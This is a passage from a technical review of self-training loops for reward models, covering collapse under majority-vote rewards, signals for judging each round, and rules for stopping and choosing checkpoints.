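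Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability p. Ding works with the log-odds z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, and splits it into two parts:

z = u + λv.

Each problem has its own u, but they all share v. In a real model, v could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem.

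If the model votes three times and training rewards the majority answer, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push on v is positive when "yes" is ahead and negative when "no" is ahead. If one problem leans towards "yes" at 60% and another leans towards "no" at 60%, they push v in opposite directions with a strength of 0.048 each, so v does not change.

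Suppose chance moves v slightly towards "yes". The first problem goes to 65% "yes" and pushes towards "yes" with a strength of 0.068, while the second goes to 55% "no" and pushes towards "no" with a strength of only 0.025. The pushes no longer cancel, so v moves further towards "yes". At 90% confidence, v moves back instead, because a nudge to 92% "yes" weakens the first push to 0.062 and a nudge to 88% "no" strengthens the second to 0.080. A nudge shared by both problems grows when confidence is below about 79% and shrinks when it is higher.

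The outcome then depends on a race. Each problem is becoming more certain of its own answer, and once most of them have passed 79%, the danger is over. But training on 1,000 problems gives each one only a thousandth of the updates, while v receives a push from all of them. The more problems there are, the longer they stay undecided and the more time a common nudge has to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which collapse becomes likely:

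N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² · log(F_max / F_start)).

Here δ is the size of the first chance nudge, F_start is the push at the initial confidence, and F_max is the push at 79%, about 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was in effect about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the formula then gives these values:

| Initial confidence | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| 55% | 190 |
| 60% | 370 |
| 70% | 1,900 |
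| 75% | 10,000 |
| 80% | No collapse at any number |

Doubling λ reduces the critical number to about a quarter. Batch size hardly matters.

Ding simulated the full process with random votes. At the start, the model's most common answer was right for 80% of the problems, and the initial confidence was 62%. With fewer than about 540 problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. With more, the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Near this threshold, chance determined which of these outcomes occurred, even in runs with identical settings, so a successful run doesn't mean the next one will succeed.

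In these simulations, collapse depended little on how long training continued. Near the critical number, the outcome was settled within about 100 passes over the problems and did not change afterwards. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. If real models behaved the same way, a run that had passed its undecided stage without heading towards collapse could continue without this particular danger. A run that was going to collapse would already be getting worse well before anyone saw its accuracy fall to chance.

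#### The test on a small network

Real networks have many shared parameters, so Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The networks trained briefly on correct answers, then on majority votes alone. Many collapsed to a single answer, more often with larger training sets and with less confident starting models.

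A second version of the network computed its output for the digits before and after swapping the two halves, and took the difference. Any change that moves all outputs in the same direction cancels out. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter back, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed when the parameter was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse in these networks.

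The theory was less accurate at predicting which networks would fail. Predictions based on the starting network correctly placed the chance of collapse above or below 50% in 71% of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth of a common nudge, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the critical numbers in the table don't show how many problems a real run can safely use.

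Ding also tried a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across problems. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned some other pattern unrelated to the task. A balanced mix of answers therefore doesn't prove that a run is going well.

### From mathematics to preferences

Most of the outright collapses occurred in training on mathematics problems, usually with majority-vote rewards. A reward model for preferences should be more stable, partly because a fixed-pool loop has no policy generating new answers to raise its reward. The empty phrases in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment could not arise in such a loop, although they could once a policy trains against the finished reward model.

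SSRM also keeps each pseudo-label fixed for the whole round, and the correction from a pair shrinks as the model's confidence in the label rises. Suppose one pair is labelled "A" and another "B", each at 60% confidence, so both corrections are 0.40. A common nudge towards "A" reduces the first to 0.35 and raises the second to 0.45, which pushes the model back. With majority votes, the same nudge would have grown. SSRM's threshold of 0.8 also happens to exclude almost exactly the range of confidence in which Ding's common nudge grows, and its seed labels continue to contradict any preference that is plainly wrong.

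A bias could still spread more slowly, from one round to the next. In Ding's terms, a reward model's preference for long answers is a shared direction, since it affects every pair at once. If that preference spread, it would also be harder to notice than a model answering "12" to every mathematics problem.

ConsistRM is closer to the systems that collapsed, because it uses reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that match its own labels. Its record of past labels should slow any common shift. But Liang and colleagues did not study very long runs, so the experience from mathematics is a good reason for caution.

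The evidence is more direct for self-rewarding loops on general instructions. DICE, which used no mathematics or majority voting, lost most of its gains in a third round, and the self-rewarded Llama 2 model of Wang and colleagues lost more than nine points in two rounds. Neither model ended up giving the same answer to everything, but both were worse after the last round than after the one before it.

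Other runs have only slowed down. *Teacher-Free Self-Training* (2026) reports runs whose gains shrank without turning into losses, and Gemma 2B's average in SSRM barely changed between the second and third rounds. Performance can therefore decline after the first few rounds, but the evidence does not support a fixed number of rounds after which it must. A rising reward does not rule out a decline, since the reward was still rising in the mathematics runs when accuracy fell.

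## Measuring whether another round is worth running

Most of the easily computed signals show only whether a reward model is still changing from round to round. Measuring whether it has improved is harder, because improvement means closer agreement with people, and the loop's own labels contain no new information about people's preferences.

### The supply of usable pairs

Huang and colleagues stop SER when neither of its two filters finds enough pairs. On HH-RLHF, the threshold is 600 pairs, less than 1% of the unlabelled pairs. The loop has to score the unlabelled pairs anyway, so this check needs no extra scoring.

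The count can be the same for a good model and a very bad one. If a model is right on 80% of the pairs that pass, swapping its two scores in every pair would make it right on only 20% of them, but the same pairs would pass.

In SSRM, He and colleagues found that the share of pseudo-labels in Gemma 2B's training set rose from 43.5% in the first round to 56.9% in the second, then levelled off at 56.5%. The average RewardBench score levelled off at the same time, so here that share was a useful sign of a plateau.

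The number of pseudo-labelled pairs was less informative for PairRM. It grew by 29% in the second round and by 42% in the third, while the average score rose by only 0.3 and 1.1 points. An increase in this number shows that the model has become more confident, but that confidence may not be justified.

A net count also doesn't show turnover. Gemma 2B's training set shrank by 3,600 pairs in the third round. That could mean 3,600 pairs left and none entered, or 50,000 left and 46,400 entered. Counting removals and additions separately takes no extra work and better shows whether the loop has settled.

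### Accuracy on a held-out set

The most direct test is to compare the old and new models on externally labelled pairs that the loop never trains on. The main question is how many pairs this takes.

If two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right. The change in accuracy is therefore the number of disagreements that the new model wins, minus the number that the old model wins, divided by the number of pairs. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is approximately

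√(d/n),

where d is the share of pairs on which the models disagree and n is the number of pairs. If they disagree on 10% of 4,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.1/4,000) = 0.005, or half a point. Suppose the new model is right on 220 of the 400 disputed pairs and the old one on 180. The gain is then one point, or two standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gain this large only about 2% of the time.

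The table gives the number of pairs needed for other cases.

| Share of pairs in dispute | Standard error of 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |

These numbers apply only if both models are scored on the same pairs. With separate sets and an accuracy of about 70%, each model would need 16,800 pairs for the difference in accuracy to have a standard error of half a percentage point.

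If two rounds disagree on a tenth of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, this formula gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. Gemma 2B's gain of 0.3 points in the third round is well within that error, so the benchmark cannot show whether the round helped.

Huang and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs 67 cents, so 4,000 would cost about $2,700. The same labels can be reused in every round. It would be cheaper to run both models on 4,000 unlabelled pairs and buy labels only for the 400 they rank differently. The other 3,600 don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the comparison is just as precise for about $270. However, this doesn't measure either model's overall accuracy, and the next round will create new disagreements that need labels.

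Errors in the human labels increase the number of pairs needed to detect a gain. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a true gain of one point shows up as 0.6 points on average, and it takes about 11,000 pairs to detect it as reliably as 4,000 perfectly labelled pairs would. Having several people label each pair reduces this problem, unless they share a bias.

A held-out set can also go out of date when the loop produces new answers. In the West-of-N experiments, the gain in accuracy on the old human comparisons shrank over the rounds, while the summaries the reward model selected kept improving. A self-rewarding loop therefore needs some freshly labelled pairs of answers from the latest model.

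Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure whether scores are comparable between prompts. Xu and colleagues measure this as the probability that a preferred answer drawn at random outscores a rejected answer drawn at random, whether or not the two belong to the same prompt. In the earlier example, with scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, accuracy on pairs is 100% but this second measure is 75%, because one of the four possible comparisons (1 against 100) is wrong. The second measure can be computed from the same held-out labels, and it matters for any loop that compares scores with a fixed cut-off, including SER, whose first filter uses the same cut-offs for every prompt. If all the scores for one type of prompt rose, those pairs would stop passing the filter even though the model still ranked them correctly.

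### Calibration and confidence

A developer can measure calibration by grouping the held-out pairs by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. This needs no labels beyond those in the held-out set, but accuracy is estimated less precisely for each group than for the whole set because each group is much smaller. With 400 pairs in a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is two percentage points.

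He et al. plotted Gemma 2B's predicted probabilities against actual outcomes. After seed training, the model was underconfident, mainly where its probabilities were between 20% and 80%. After three rounds, its probabilities matched the outcomes much more closely, especially at high confidence. In that run, the verdicts above the threshold could therefore be trusted more at the end than at the beginning.

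They also report that the model's confidence rose, meaning the probability it gives to the correct label. This was mostly near 50% after seed training and much higher after three rounds. The confidence that SSRM compares with its threshold is instead the probability of whichever label the model prefers. Both can rise without any improvement, as in the following example, where self-training changes none of the model's verdicts.

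| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each verdict | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average probability of the correct label | 58% | 68% |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.61 | 0.93 |

As the model becomes more certain, the average probability it gives the correct label rises because it is right more often than wrong. The logarithmic penalty, also used in Bradley–Terry training, rises too because confident mistakes add heavily to it. Tracking that penalty on the held-out set is a simple way to catch growing overconfidence.

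He et al. anticipated this objection and cite the model's better calibration as evidence that it was not just becoming more confidently wrong. The argument is reasonable, and the model's RewardBench score also rose by ten points. But they show calibration for only one model, before and after the whole run, so it is unclear in which round calibration improved or whether it had begun to worsen.

Other self-training loops have made calibration worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested three methods of self-improvement and found that overconfidence grew with each round. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy on the fifth of its answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7%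 to 80.0%. A similar decline in a reward model would be serious, because a confidence filter selects the model's most confident verdicts for the next round.

The usual calibration error hardly reflected the change because the model started with an average confidence of 96.3%, which left little room for it to become more overconfident. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model before the first round by choosing a temperature, a number that divides its log-odds before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 2, for example, lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. With this calibrated start, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points after five rounds.

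Most of the increase in confidence came from training on each answer twice. With two passes, the model's uncertainty about its own answers fell to 79.5% of its level in the previous round, compared with 94.4% with a single pass. Rising confidence can therefore be a by-product of the training settings.

A new temperature can correct a general rise in confidence, but it can't make the most confident verdicts more accurate, because for a choice between two answers it doesn't change which verdicts are the most confident. Sumit and colleagues also chose the temperature without labels, setting it in each round so that the model's average uncertainty on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. In nearly every variant of their loop, the calibration error was within 0.01 of the error with labels. However, this method works only if the right amount of uncertainty stays the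 same. In SSRM, accuracy rose by ten points or more, and the method would have removed confidence that this gain justified.

Labels used for calibration should also be separate from the training data. PerSPL refits its calibration curves only on human-labelled pairs, so pseudo-labels are not checked against themselves. But the reward model also trains on those pairs, so it probably separates the better response from the worse one more clearly in them than in new pairs.

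### Categories, length and variety

Average accuracy can hide large losses on one kind of prompt, as it did for PairRM on hard chat questions. Splitting the held-out results by category reveals such losses, but the estimates are less precise. If the two models being compared disagree on 10% of the pairs in a category of 456, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.5 points. Reducing it to half a point in each of five categories would take 20,000 pairs in total, so most developers will only be able to detect the larger losses.

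Checking more categories also produces more false alarms. If nothing has really changed, the chance that at least one of ten categories falls by more than two standard errors is about 21%. A suspicious drop is a good reason to label more pairs in that category before drawing a conclusion.

Answer length needs its own check because a reward model can become more biased towards long answers without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60% of the held-out pairs. The reward model is right on 75% of these pairs and 65% of the rest, or 71% overall. If another round of training moves those accuracies to 81% and 56%, the overall accuracy is still 71%. Without human labels, a developer can track how often the model scores the longer answer higher, but cannot tell whether an increase is a mistake.

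Variety matters most in loops where the model writes new answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a plain self-training loop on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. The variance of the rewards, the entropy of the policy and two measures of repeated wording gave no clear warning. The average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts did fall, from 2.6 to 1.4, but counting them requires known answers, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

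The selected pairs can become less varied even when the pool of answers is fixed. Comparing the mix of topics and answer lengths in the selected pairs with the mix in the whole pool takes almost no compute. If mathematics makes up 20% of the pool but only 3% of the selected pairs, the next model will learn little about mathematics.

### Agreement between rounds

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the models from two successive rounds give the same verdict. Measuring it requires no labels, and it limits how much accuracy can have changed. If the models agree on 98% of pairs drawn from the same source as the held-out set, accuracy can have changed by at most about two points. The disagreement rate is also the d in the formula for the standard error, so measuring it first shows how many labels a proper comparison will need.

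As in the CREAM experiments, high agreement shows only that the loop has nearly converged, not that its judgments are correct. Agreement is even less informative in ConsistRM, where Liang and colleagues train the model to match labels based partly on earlier rounds, so the training objective directly produces some of the agreement.

Comparing only consecutive rounds can also miss slow drift. Five rounds that each change 3% of the verdicts could together change up to 15%, so a developer should compare each model with the seed model as well. Comparing it with the model from two rounds earlier shows whether the loop is alternating between two sets of verdicts.

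### Iterated generalised cross-validation

The seed labels are also outside labels, but the seed model trained on them, so its error on them is too small to use for judging later rounds. Cross-validation avoids this by leaving out an example, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. Repeating the whole loop for every example would take far too much computation, however. For their linear model, Wu and colleagues found a shortcut they call iterated generalised cross-validation.

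In linear regression, an example's label affects the model's prediction for that example by a fixed proportion, its leverage. If raising the label by 1 raises the prediction by 0.8, the leverage is 0.8. Let h₀ be the average leverage in the seed model, and let h_t be the average effect of a seed label on the prediction that the model makes for the same example after round t. The estimated error after round t is the average, over all the seed examples, of

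[(y − ŷ_t) + M_t · (y − ŷ₀)]², with M_t = h_t/(1 − h₀).

Here y is the seed label, ŷ₀ is the seed model's prediction and ŷ_t is the prediction after round t. The added term approximates how much larger the error would have been if the seed model had never seen the label. (The formula for M_t printed in the paper leaves out a division by the number of seed examples.)

Suppose a seed label is 5, the seed model predicts 4.8 and the model after two rounds predicts 4.5. Their errors are 0.2 and 0.5. If h₀ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.4, the multiplier is 4 for the seed model and 2 for the later one. The corrected errors are 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the later model is better. The seed model's uncorrected error was small mostly because the model had fitted the label.

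Wu and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of features and seed examples grow in proportion, the estimate approaches the true error plus the variance of the label noise. The noise adds the same amount in every round, so it doesn't affect which round has the lowest estimate. In their simulations, the estimate followed the U-shaped error curve and identified the best round without held-out data.

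The proof requires normally distributed inputs, a new and independent batch in every round, and noise in the seed labels only. It also requires that the way later rounds act on the seed model not depend on the seed labels. A typical reward-model loop violates most of these conditions. A fixed pool reuses its inputs, and a confidence filter selects pairs using predictions that depend on the seed labels. SSRM also trains on the seed labels again in every round. Wu and colleagues leave reused inputs and filtered labels to future work, and in their experiment with an image-recognition network they measured the error on ordinary test images instead of estimating it this way.

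For a real reward model, cross-validation can still turn the seed labels into a test. A developer could split them into five parts and run the loop five times, holding out a different part for testing each time. For SSRM with Llama 3 8B, a run of three rounds takes roughly 140 GPU-hours of training by He and colleagues' figures, so five runs would take about 700. Buying a few thousand new labels may well be cheaper. Each run also starts with a fifth fewer seed labels, so its best round may differ slightly from the full loop's.

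### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, which measures how much a round's training data differs from that of the round before. They call it learnable information gain. It is computed in three steps:

1. Train a small language model, the proxy, on the texts from the previous round. Wang and colleagues use one with 160 million parameters and make a single pass over the data.
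2. Let the proxy score the texts from both rounds. A text's score is its average negative log-probability per token, so familiar text scores low and unfamiliar text scores high.
3. Subtract the previous round's average score from the new round's average.

If the previous round's texts average 1.2 nats per token and the new round's average 1.5, the gain is 0.3. If both rounds contain the same kind of text, the gain is zero, no matter how poor the proxy is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the proxy adds about 2% to the computation in each round.

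If the proxy matched the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain would be

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) + H(p_t) − H(p_(t−1)).

Here p_t is the distribution of texts in round t, KL is the divergence between the two rounds, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty about which text will come next. Both KL and H are measured per token. The divergence is positive whenever the distribution changes, at least if texts stay the same length. But entropy can fall by as much or more when the texts become less varied, so the gain can be zero while the data is still changing.

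In the earlier example of sharpening, the first round moved a model from a 60:40 split between a wrong and a right answer to 69:31. If each answer is a single token, the divergence is 0.02 and the entropy falls by 0.06, so the gain is about −0.04. A move from 60:40 to 50:50 would give a gain of about +0.04. A low gain means that a round adds little new text. However, the values would be the same if the first answer were the right one, so a high gain does not mean that the new text is good. The empty phrases in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, for example, would have raised the gain when they first appeared.

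Wang and colleagues also prove that the gain shrinks from round to round, but they assume that the divergence and the change in entropy do not grow, which is most of what they need to prove. The experiments are better evidence. The gain reached zero in the third round of the loop whose accuracy peaked in the fourth. Across six self-training methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

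They then used the same six methods to compare ways of choosing the final model, including a rule that stops after two rounds of low gain.

| Final model chosen by | Average accuracy | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Always running 15 rounds | 39.0% | 15 |
| Low information gain | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Held-out accuracy | 47.0% | 7.7 |
| Best test result, known only afterwards | 47.2% | 7.7 |

Stopping the loop based on information gain avoided most of the loss from running too long and required no labels, though it tended to stop a little early. Stopping based on held-out accuracy worked better for five of the six methods and equally well for the sixth, so a developer who has labels should use them.

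The signal is also fairly robust to small datasets. Using a quarter of the texts gave the same stopping round in 78% of trials and was never off by more than two rounds. The signal failed when the loop switched from mathematics to programming and the proxy had seen only mathematics. The warning came two rounds after the peak, but training the proxy on the first round of programming problems fixed the delay.

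None of these tests used a learned reward model. In a fixed-pool loop, the texts never change, so the gain mostly reflects which pairs pass the filter. Adding the verdict to each text would hardly help. If a pair takes up 500 tokens and the proxy gives the old verdict a 90% probability, reversing the verdict adds only 0.004 nats per token, so reversing every verdict in the pool would barely affect the gain. The gain is better suited to self-rewarding loops, where the answers are new.

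### Which signal detects which failure

Of these signals, only those based on outside labels can show that a reward model is moving away from people's preferences. The others are still useful between tests against outside labels, because they cost little and can show when the next test is worth paying for.

| Signal | Outside labels | Failures it detects | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of usable pairs | None | A filter that no longer finds pairs | Confident mistakes |
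| Held-out accuracy | About 4,000, or only the disputed pairs | A general loss of accuracy | Losses that cancel out, overconfidence |
| Calibration and logarithmic penalty | Same held-out set | Overconfidence, unreliable pseudo-labels | Losses in a small category |
| Accuracy by category and length | Same set, preferably larger | Forgotten preferences, growing length bias | Small losses, biases the labellers share |
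| Variety of answers or kept pairs | None | Repetition, a filter that drops whole topics | Varied but wrong answers |
| Agreement between rounds | None | Rounds that change almost nothing, alternating verdicts | Stable mistakes |
| Iterated generalised cross-validation | Seed labels only | Signal forgetting in linear models | Not tested on language models |
| Learnable information gain | None | Rounds that add little new text | New but wrong text, changed labels in a fixed pool |

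## Setting a stopping rule and a maximum number of rounds

A stopping rule needs a minimum gain, which is the smallest improvement that counts as progress, and a patience, which is the number of rounds the loop may run without such an improvement. With a minimum gain of one point and a patience of two, the loop ends once two rounds in a row have failed to beat the best earlier score by a point. The developer also has to set a maximum number of rounds in case the rule never ends the loop, and choose which round's model to keep, since the last one is often not the best. It is better to decide all this before the first round, because it is easy to justify an extra round after a disappointing score.

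### Minimum gain and patience

He et al. ran SSRM for a preset three rounds and published the score after each, so we can work out when a simple stopping rule would have ended training. The table gives each round's gain in average RewardBench score and the result of applying a rule with a minimum gain of one point and a patience of one.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Effect of the rule |
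|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.90 | 6.90 | 0.30 | Stops after round 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.15 | 3.80 | 1.41 | Never stops before the cap |
| PairRM | 10.66 | 0.29 | 1.14 | Stops after round 2 |

The rule saves no rounds for Gemma, whose run ended after round 3 anyway, and it stops PairRM one round before a further gain of 1.14 points. A patience of two would have let PairRM continue, but it would also have let the other two models run to the end, so it has little effect in a loop of three rounds.

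The smaller gains, from 0.29 to 1.41 points, are close to the benchmark's sampling error. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 358 prompts for ordinary chat, 456 for hard chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. The SSRM averages weight the four categories equally, so one ordinary chat prompt counts about four times as much as one reasoning prompt. With these weights, the standard error of a gain is about 0.7 points if the two models disagree on 10% of the pairs in each category, and 0.9 points if they disagree on 20%. Llama's second-round gain is clearly real. PairRM's gain of 1.14 points could be chance, and so could the shortfall that would have stopped it a round earlier.

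At a standard error of 0.7 points, a model that has not improved will show a gain of more than one point about 7% of the time. If the minimum gain is zero, it will seem to improve half the time. *Regimes* (2026) describes this problem in a loop that automatically revises an AI agent. The loop accepted any revision that raised held-out accuracy, and in one run the total improvement fell from 9 points after the third accepted revision to 1 point at the end. The paper proposes a minimum gain of about two points and a plateau rule based on how many verdicts change by chance, but has not yet tested either.

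A high minimum gain has the opposite fault. If a round truly improves the model by one point, a one-point threshold will miss the improvement half the time. Patience makes up for some of these misses, and also for real setbacks that later rounds repair. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to judge answers to questions about images. For most open-ended questions, the model wrote an answer and then a second version with deliberate mistakes, so the first answer should win. Only the judge's verdicts that agreed with this were kept to train the next judge. Over four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, rose from 38.3% to 45.2% and then 52.1%, fell to 48.8%, and recovered to 53.8%.

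A patience of one would have ended this run after the third round, with a best accuracy 1.7 points below the fourth round's. The example also shows why each round should be compared with the best earlier round and not just the previous one. The fourth round gained 5.0 points on the third, but most of that gain recovered accuracy lost in the third round. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose by 1.7 points in the third round, so a developer with both results would have had less reason to stop there.

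If the developer saves every round's model, waiting longer to stop uses more computing time but doesn't reduce quality, because the best model is still available when the loop ends. Without saved models, the loss in quality depends on how quickly performance declines. In the 15-round mathematics run of Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked in the fourth round but didn't start to decline until the ninth. DICE, by contrast, lost most of its gains in a single round.

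### A plateau formula with smoothing

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) gives an explicit plateau rule that takes account of how much data each round added. It comes from a loop in which an AI agent looks for a language model's weaknesses, adds training examples to correct them and retrains the model. The rule first divides the gain by the amount of new data:

return_t = (score_t − score_(t−1)) / (examples added in round t, in tens of thousands).

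It then smooths the result, so that a single unusual round has less influence:

smoothed_t = 0.3 · return_t + 0.7 · smoothed_(t−1).

The loop has reached a plateau when the last three smoothed values are all below 0.1 points per 10,000 examples. For example, if the smoothed value is 2 and the next round gains one point from 20,000 new examples, that round's return is 0.5 and the new smoothed value is 1.55.

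With these settings, the rule reacts slowly. If the smoothed value is 2 and the score then stops improving, the value takes nine rounds to drop below 0.1, and it takes two more rounds to get three such values in a row. That may suit an agent that runs many small experiments, but it is far too slow for a reward-model loop of three or four rounds, which would need much less smoothing or none.

Dividing the gain by the amount of new data can also mislead in a loop like SSRM. Llama's second round added 195,600 pairs to the training set and its third only 61,000, so the return rose from 0.19 to 0.23 even though the gain fell by more than half. Gemma's training set shrank slightly in the third round, so the formula gives a negative return even though the score went up. SSRM retrains on the whole set each round, so the size of that set would be a better measure of how much computation a round takes.

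When progress plateaus in Sage-Evolve, the agent changes what it measures instead of ending the run. It first breaks the score down by type of failure, then adds harder problems, and then related tasks. On two tests of reading long documents, progress had stalled because many answers ran on until they were cut off, which the overall score did not show. When the agent counted the overlong answers, it traced them to new training examples that lacked the written reasoning found in the older ones. Correcting the examples cut the overlong answers from 31% to 8% on one of the tests and raised both scores by about three points. Across eight benchmarks, changing the measurements at each plateau raised the average from 66.4 to 73.7, compared with a loop that tracked only the overall score and used a similar amount of data.

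This is a good reason to look at a reward model's failures by category before ending a loop, much as SER gained from switching to its second filter. The loop still needs a cap, since a developer can always think of something else to measure.

Some definitions of a plateau can be applied only after a run ends. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a smooth curve to all of a run's validation scores and marks the earliest point where the curve is flat and close to its best later value. This is a fair way to compare finished runs, but the best later value is unknown during a run. The paper uses a separate rule to end training.

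### Which checkpoint to keep

Keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest held-out score requires choosing a measure, because different measures can peak in different rounds. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite computer-checked mathematical proofs. The model wrote new versions of each proof, a program checked and scored them, and the model trained on pairs of better and worse versions. They ran this loop separately for three aims: shorter proofs, proofs with more self-contained parts (modularity), and proofs that name fewer outside results (dependencies). The table gives the average improvement over the original proofs.

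| Aim | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | Not run |

Ahuja and colleagues trained for each aim until the validation score fell, then kept the best checkpoint for that aim. Keeping the last model instead would have lost a third of the modularity score. But a rule that stops at the first fall can stop too early, because the fall may be temporary. The image judges recovered from a dip, and the proof-writing model might also have recovered in a fifth round.

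Separate checkpoints are practical when each model has one job. A reward model usually has to judge every kind of prompt, so the developer has to choose one checkpoint as a compromise. In SSRM, Llama 3 8B had its best average score in the third round but its best hard chat score in the second. The second-round model might be the better choice for an assistant that mostly handles subtle instructions, though the difference on hard chat may be partly chance.

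Developers can handle such conflicts by setting a tolerance, the largest loss they will accept on any important measure. Sage-Evolve rejects new training data that lowers the main benchmark score by more than half a point. For a single category of a few hundred pairs, half a point is well below the sampling error, so a limit this strict would reject many harmless rounds.

The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues shows why a tolerance is useful. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% for the seed model to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average length of its answers more than doubled, which Yuan and colleagues say may explain part of the increase. Over the same two rounds, its scores fell from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. A stopping rule based only on the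 win rate would have let training continue despite these losses.

They also chose checkpoints within each round. They saved the model every 200 training steps and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. If about two-thirds of such comparisons have a clear winner, the standard error of the difference between the win and loss rates is about five percentage points. The check can therefore detect a collapse within a round but not a small decline.

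When the models from two rounds perform too similarly to tell which is better, the earlier one is the safer default, because it has trained less on its own labelling mistakes.

### Keeping the final test set out of the choice

The final score should come from a different set than the one used to choose the round. Each round's measured accuracy depends partly on luck, and picking the highest score favours the luckiest round. Suppose ten rounds produce equally good models, and any two of them disagree on 10% of the pairs in each RewardBench category. The best of the ten scores will then be about 0.7 points too high on average. With four rounds, the excess is about 0.5 points, which is more than Gemma gained in its third round.

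The chosen model may still be good, but its held-out score overstates its performance, so the score can't be fairly compared with that of a model trained for a fixed number of rounds. A fair comparison uses the held-out set to choose the round, then measures the chosen model once on a separate test set. Trying another round because the test result is disappointing means that the test set is also being used to choose the model, so it no longer provides an independent measurement.

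Published work often uses the same benchmark to decide when to stop and to report results. Lin and colleagues defined a plateau as a relative improvement of less than 1% over three consecutive rounds on either of two benchmarks, and took their main results from the same two benchmarks. Over the last three of the four rounds they report, accuracy rose by 19% on one and 4% on the other in relative terms, so training had not met their stopping condition. They write that returns diminished after the fourth round, presumably in further rounds that they don't report. Sage-Evolve reports the best checkpoint on the benchmark that guided its loop. SSRM preset the number of rounds and took its final score from the last one, so the choice of round did not inflate the score.

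*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the training reward rather than test accuracy to set the length of training in one of its experiments, on writing database queries. That is reasonable when the reward comes from outside the model, but a self-labelling loop still needs a separate set of outside labels.

### Estimating the gain still to come

If the gains shrink by a constant factor, a developer can estimate how much the remaining rounds would add. Let g be the latest gain and r its ratio to the gain before. The next gains would be g · r, g · r² and so on, which add up to

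g · r / (1 − r).

Llama's gains in SSRM fit this pattern closely. The second and third gains were each 0.37 times the one before. At that rate, a fourth round would add about 0.5 points and a fifth 0.2, and all rounds from the fourth on would add about 0.8 in total. The model would level off at about 85.0%, below the 86.2% it reached with all the original labels. Under a one-point rule, the fourth round would be the last.

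The close fit may be a coincidence, since three gains provide only two ratios. The estimate is also very sensitive to measurement error. If the third gain were 0.7 points lower, the estimated remaining gain would be 0.2 points. If the third gain were 0.7 points higher, the estimate would be about 2.5 points. The loop could therefore be practically finished or well worth continuing.

The formula fails on the other two models. Gemma's second gain was 2.4 times its first, so the formula predicts a gain of 16 points in the third round, but the actual gain was 0.3. After PairRM's second round, the formula predicts that less than 0.01 points of gain remain, but the next round added 1.14.

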